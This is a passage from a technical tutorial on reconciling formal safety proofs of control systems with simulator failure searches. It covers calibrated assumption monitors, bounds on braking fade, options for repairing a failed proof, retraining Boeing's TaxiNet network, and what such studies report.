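The percentages leave out some of the hardest tasks. Because of planning or control failures, 7 of the 163 tasks produced no log in the simple simulator and 19 produced none in AWSIM. An earlier version of the paper counted 41 failed AWSIM tasks, which Ishii reran after attributing the count to a probable fault in running the batch. Other AWSIM runs stopped before the end of the route for unknown reasons, mostly where the path curved sharply. Ishii argues that excluding failed tasks does not threaten the validity of the results. That is reasonable for judging whether the monitor is sound, but the 77.3% describes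 only the driving that AWSIM recorded.

The tasks were random routes, not ones found by a failure search. Neither theorem concerns collisions, so a run that meets every condition could still hit a pedestrian standing on the planned path.

### Estimating whether the assumptions hold

A yes-or-no monitor needs to observe everything in the conditions. Some assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise, cannot be observed directly, but later measurements make them more or less plausible. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore estimate the probability that each assumption holds. Their method has three steps:

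1. Prove the system safe under a list of explicit assumptions, joined by "and" or "or".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on recorded data. In a calibrated monitor, the assumption holds in 80% of the cases with a confidence of 0.8.
3. Combine the confidences. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest choice is to multiply them.

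Multiplying the probabilities of the individual assumptions gives the exact probability that they all hold only if the assumptions are independent. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.8, so the product is 0.64. The true probability that both hold is 0.8 if they always fail together, which makes the product too low, and 0.6 if they never fail together, which makes it too high.

Ruchkin and colleagues bound the average calibration error of the product. They assume, among other things, that the two assumptions are independent of each other once the combined confidence is known. If the monitors' calibration errors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their outputs have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the error of the product is at most

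$$\max\big(4e_1e_2,\ \ \sigma_1\sigma_2 + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\big).$$

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, the bound is 0.19.

The combined confidence is also an estimate of the chance that the run is safe. If the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety, so the estimate can be too high only if the confidence in the assumptions is too high. Even when that confidence is accurate, the estimate can be too low, because a run may stay safe after an assumption fails. The method therefore predicts safety well only if broken assumptions usually lead to failure.

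They tested this on two systems with neural network controllers. The first was a simulated car that has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill in time. The second was an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Their proof for the underwater vehicle used a linear model, and they used a high-fidelity simulator in place of the real vehicle. In a third of the runs, a fin jammed and limited how fast the vehicle could turn.

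Each system had one monitor for the state (the car's start or the vehicle's current position) and one for the equations of motion. The ranking score below is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the observed frequency of safe cases.

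| Monitor | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Equations only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The product was clearly better than either monitor alone for the car, but barely better than the state monitor for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method can do better, but they need training on recordings of both monitors together, whereas with the product, separate teams can calibrate their monitors independently. After an assumption failed, the car was still safe in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%, so the assumptions were relevant to safety in both.

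Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the product's outputs into ten ranges, the average confidence in the worst range exceeded the frequency of safety by about 0.18 in both systems. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence eliminated it for the underwater vehicle but raised the average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, recalibration had almost no effect because confidences above 0.9 remained too high. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than as a final judgment of safety.

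The calibration, like the bounds from random samples, does not hold for runs that a failure search has selected. Crashes that a search finds while the confidence is high are still worth collecting, because in each one either an assumption failed without lowering the confidence, or the assumptions held and the proof should have ruled out the crash.

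## Choosing a repair and stating the combined result

If a replay shows that the proof and the simulator search used different requirements, both should use the same one. If it shows that the proof is wrong, someone has to fix the verification tool. An engineer has more options when the disturbance exceeded the bound assumed in the proof, and can change the verified model, the simulator, the controller or the conditions under which the machine may operate. These repairs lead to different safety claims, some much weaker than others.

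### The price of a wide bound

The quickest repair is to widen $W$ until it contains the residuals that fell outside it. This keeps the equations and the tool unchanged and does not require knowing what caused the error. However, it also enlarges the reachable set, which may then overlap the unsafe set even if the simulator never fails.

*ConDR* (2026) measured this trade-off for a learned safety filter that keeps an evader away from a pursuer. The experiment made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same percentage, while the filter still assumed the original speeds. Filters were trained with safety margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each filter's collision rate held steady until the mismatch roughly equalled its margin, then got worse. But the overlap between the region the filter treated as safe and the correct safe region fell roughly in proportion to the margin, so a larger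 margin reduces usable space even if the mismatch it protects against never occurs.

*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) points out that a worst-case bound must cover even rare outliers in the data, which often makes it excessively conservative.

### Two bounds for the fading brakes

In the braking example, the car travels at 20 m/s and its brakes fade from 5 to 3 m/s². A constant bound that covers the fade must be 3 m/s² from the start, so the worst-case stopping distance is $20^2/(2\times 3) = 66.7$ metres.

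In the recorded crash, however, the brakes faded only once the car had slowed to 10 m/s. A bound that depends on the state can take this into account by requiring at least 4.5 m/s² above 10 m/s and at least 3 m/s² from there down. If $v$ is the highest speed at which the bound allows fading, the worst stopping distance in metres is

$$D(v) = \frac{20^2 - v^2}{2\times 4.5} + \frac{v^2}{2\times 3} = 44.4 + \frac{v^2}{18},$$

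which is 50.0 for $v = 10$.

| Weakest braking that the model allows | Worst stopping distance | Contains the recorded crash? | Obstacle at 55 m | Obstacle at 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s² at every speed (original) | 44.4 m | No | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
| 3 m/s² at every speed | 66.7 m | Yes | Proof fails | Proof fails |
| 4.5 m/s² above 10 m/s, 3 m/s² below | 50.0 m | Yes | Proof succeeds | Proof fails |

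With the obstacle at 55 metres, only the speed-dependent bound both covers the recorded braking and allows a proof. With the obstacle at 45 metres, neither of the wider bounds should allow a proof, because the models that use them both include the run that crashed.

When a bound on deceleration changes at a threshold speed, the car can cross that threshold partway through a time step. Suppose a half-second step begins at 11 m/s. The brakes deliver 5 m/s² for 0.2 seconds, until the car reaches 10 m/s, and 3 m/s² for the rest of the step. The average is 3.8 m/s², which is below the lower bound of 4.5 m/s² set by the speed at the start of the step. The weaker bound must therefore apply to every step that could end below 10 m/s. At a maximum deceleration of 5.5 m/s², this includes all steps that begin at or below 12.75 m/s. The worst stopping distance rises to at most 53.5 metres, still less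 than 55 metres.

State-dependent bounds also take more work. For a robot with two state variables and two commands, Sangeerth and Jagtap needed about a day and a half to collect the data and fit the gap function. A poor division of the state space can also give a worse result than a simpler bound. When Geng and colleagues divided the positions of their hill-climbing car into two regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to more than 9 over the run, compared with 5.5 to 6.6 for time-dependent bounds. They needed four regions to do better than the best time-dependent bound.

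### If the brakes fade earlier

The speed-dependent bound relies on the brakes staying strong above 10 m/s, but the recorded crash is only one example of how they behave. Suppose the car has just come down a long hill and its brakes fade after half a second. By then it has covered 9.4 metres and slowed to 17.5 m/s. It needs another 51.0 metres to stop, or 60.4 in all, so it hits the obstacle at 55 metres while travelling at 5.7 m/s.

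The theorem is still true, but this run breaks its assumption in the step that begins at 0.5 seconds. An assumption monitor that checks every half second would raise an alarm at 1.0 seconds, when the car needs 42.7 metres but has 37.3 left. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that in practice engineers choose such bounds from data or by judgement, and that the guarantee holds only if the bound covers everything that occurs.

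An engineer can reduce this risk by using the spare distance. $D(v)$ reaches 55 metres at 13.8 m/s, so the proof would still succeed with a bound that allowed fading from 13.7 m/s down. This bound tolerates earlier fading without restricting the car further. Finding the widest bound that still gives a proof is worthwhile, even if the data seem to justify a narrower one.

### Adding the missing effect

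A model that includes brake heat can distinguish a cold start from a hot one. Suppose that measurements show the brakes fading once they have absorbed 150 joules per kilogram of the car's mass, which is the energy the car loses in slowing from 20 to 10 m/s. If they already hold $q$ joules per kilogram when braking begins, and cooling is negligible, they fade at the speed $v$ for which $v^2 = 100 + 2q$. The worst stopping distance is then

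$$50 + \frac{q}{9} \text{ metres.}$$

The stopping distance is 50.0 metres with cold brakes and 66.7 metres with fully heated ones, so the two earlier bounds are the extremes of this model. With the obstacle at 55 metres, the proof succeeds if $q$ is below 45, which is slightly less than the heat from one full stop from 9.5 m/s. The new theorem therefore gives a condition on the starting state that someone can check before driving.

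The extra variable makes the reachability problem harder, and the heat equation may be inaccurate. Adding an effect is most worthwhile when the cause is known and a constant bound would be far too wide. If many small effects contribute to the residual, widening $W$ is usually more practical.

### Restricting the conditions, correcting the simulator or changing the controller

Restricting the operating conditions can make a proof possible where widening the bound alone would not. With the obstacle at 45 metres, the constant bound permits speeds up to 16.4 m/s, and the speed-dependent bound permits speeds up to 18.8 m/s if its assumption holds. A restriction is useful only if the machine can enforce it. Software can limit speed, but enforcing a rule that the brakes must be cool requires a temperature sensor or a reliable estimate of the temperature.

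Correcting the simulator is appropriate when there is evidence against it besides its disagreement with the proof. For the Euler crashes in highway-env, a finer time step provided that evidence. For the brakes, it would have to come from measurements of real brakes. If real brakes hold 4.5 m/s² throughout a stop, the simulated fade is wrong and the original theorem covers them. If nobody has measured them, removing the fade just because it breaks the theorem would hide a possible danger.

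The same rule applies to a simple model that imitates a slower one. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIsTEO, a tool that searches a fast approximation for failures and reruns each one in the original model. If a failure does not recur there, the tool uses the result to refine the approximation. This works because everyone agrees that the original model is the reference.

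The controller has to change when the failure is real and no acceptable restriction prevents it. At 20 m/s and 45 metres, the car already brakes as hard as it can, so a better controller would have to start braking sooner or approach more slowly. Changing a neural network controller usually means retraining it, and the outcome is hard to predict.

### Retraining Boeing's taxiing network

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) shows both how to find the cause of a failure and how uncertain the results of retraining can be. It reports tests of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network estimates an aircraft's offset and heading from a wing camera, and a handwritten controller steers the aircraft along the runway's centre line.

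The tests used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test scenes, runs them in a simulator (here X-Plane) and records violations. The scenes varied in the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line. It had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay that close for the rest of the 30-second run. It met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

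Plots of the results against each variable showed that the aircraft did badly in the early morning and veered off where another runway crossed its own. On clear afternoons, its performance fluctuated for no obvious reason. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, so they repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off, and the fluctuations disappeared. Since real aircraft also cast shadows, this was a fault to repair in the network rather than in the simulator.

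They then replaced the network's estimates with the true offset and heading and reran the failures. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the steering controller did not need changing.

They first trained three new networks on as many images as the original used. They also made three versions of the first new network by training it further with 20% more images.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
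|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random scenes, plus 20% more of the same | 85% | Not given |
| Random scenes, plus 20% from failures that a search found | 82% | Not given |
| Random scenes, plus 20% from the crossing | 73% | Not given |

Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. Fixing the behaviour at the crossing was harder. The network with the best overall score still typically strayed several metres near the crossing, and it did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway. Adding crossing images to an existing training set reduced the overall success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues trained one network of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.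 They consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet as a prototype not meant for deployment.

### Why both analyses must run again

A new controller changes both the verified model and the simulator, because both contain it. The old proof does not cover the new controller, which may fail where the old one was safe, as the network with extra crossing images probably did. The new controller may also take the machine into states where nobody has measured the residuals. On the brake test bench of Lützow and colleagues, doubling one gain in the control software took a run outside the old reachable sets.

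If only $W$ changes, the simulator behaves as before, so its old crashes remain. The proof must be rerun because the model is different, and the search must be rerun because it now tests a different claim. The new search should look for steps outside the new $W$ as well as for crashes.

Correcting the simulator does not invalidate a theorem about $M$. But if engineers fitted $W$ to residuals from the old simulator, they have to refit it and repeat the proof with the new $W$. The correction may also expose new crashes, since coarse Euler steps can hide collisions as well as cause them.

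Both analyses are needed even when one gives a good result. The network that Prebet and colleagues retrained in highway-env, for example, never crashed in its test runs but failed verification.

Replaying the old failures is a quick first test of any repair. It cannot replace a fresh search, because engineers usually design the repair to handle exactly those failures.

### What to report

A study that compares a proof with a failure search should give readers enough detail to repeat the comparison:

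- Both models and the exact controller. The colour-image results of Akinwande and colleagues use a different perception network from the one released with the benchmark. They state this clearly, and without it a reader would attribute the proof to the wrong system.
- The projection $P$, including the points on the vehicle from which each model measures distance.
- The starting set $X_0$, the unsafe set and the time that the proof covers.
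- The disturbance set $W$, with its units and its origin. A bound from physics, a fit to recorded runs and an engineer's guess support different claims.
- The integration step, the control period and the step of the verified model.
- How the study tested inclusion. This means the number of runs, how the researchers chose them, the largest residuals, and whether they had already used the same runs to fit $W$.
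- What happened to each failure on replay. The report should give the first step outside $W$, or state that there was none. Akinwande and colleagues recompute unsafe runs in higher-precision arithmetic before counting them. In the competition that Khandait and colleagues describe, participants submit the inputs that caused each failure, and an organiser checks them.
- The search budget and what the searchers knew. In the same competition, some tools could use 1,500 simulations per search and another used 100. One team also wrote hints for its tool after studying how each benchmark model worked. Boeing, by contrast, did not tell the VerifAI testers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim at known gaps.

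Unfinished work needs its own category, separate from failures of the method. Akinwande and colleagues left 1,825 cells undecided in their colour-image benchmark, but their method had failed on only three of them. They had not yet analysed the other 1,822. They report using 550 hours on a graphics processor and estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 hours in total.

### A combined statement for the braking car

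A combined statement for an obstacle at 55 metres and time steps of 0.01 seconds could read as follows. The numbers of runs are invented.

> The verified model describes the distance and speed of a car that brakes fully from at most 20 m/s, at least 55 metres from a stationary obstacle. The brakes deliver at least 4.5 m/s², or at least 3 m/s² in any step during which the speed is 10 m/s or lower. The proof shows that this car always stops within 50.1 metres. In 1,500 random simulator runs that began with cold brakes, every residual stayed within these bounds, which the engineers had chosen beforehand. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.2% of such runs break the bounds. A search for larger residuals in another 1,500 runs with cold brakes found none. The proof does not cover brakes that are already hot. In one simulator run with hot brakes, the brakes faded after 0.5 seconds and the car hit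 the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. An earlier crash, with the obstacle at 45 metres, is also a run of the verified model, so the car is unsafe at that distance in both the model and the simulator. Nobody has yet compared the simulated fade with measurements of real brakes.
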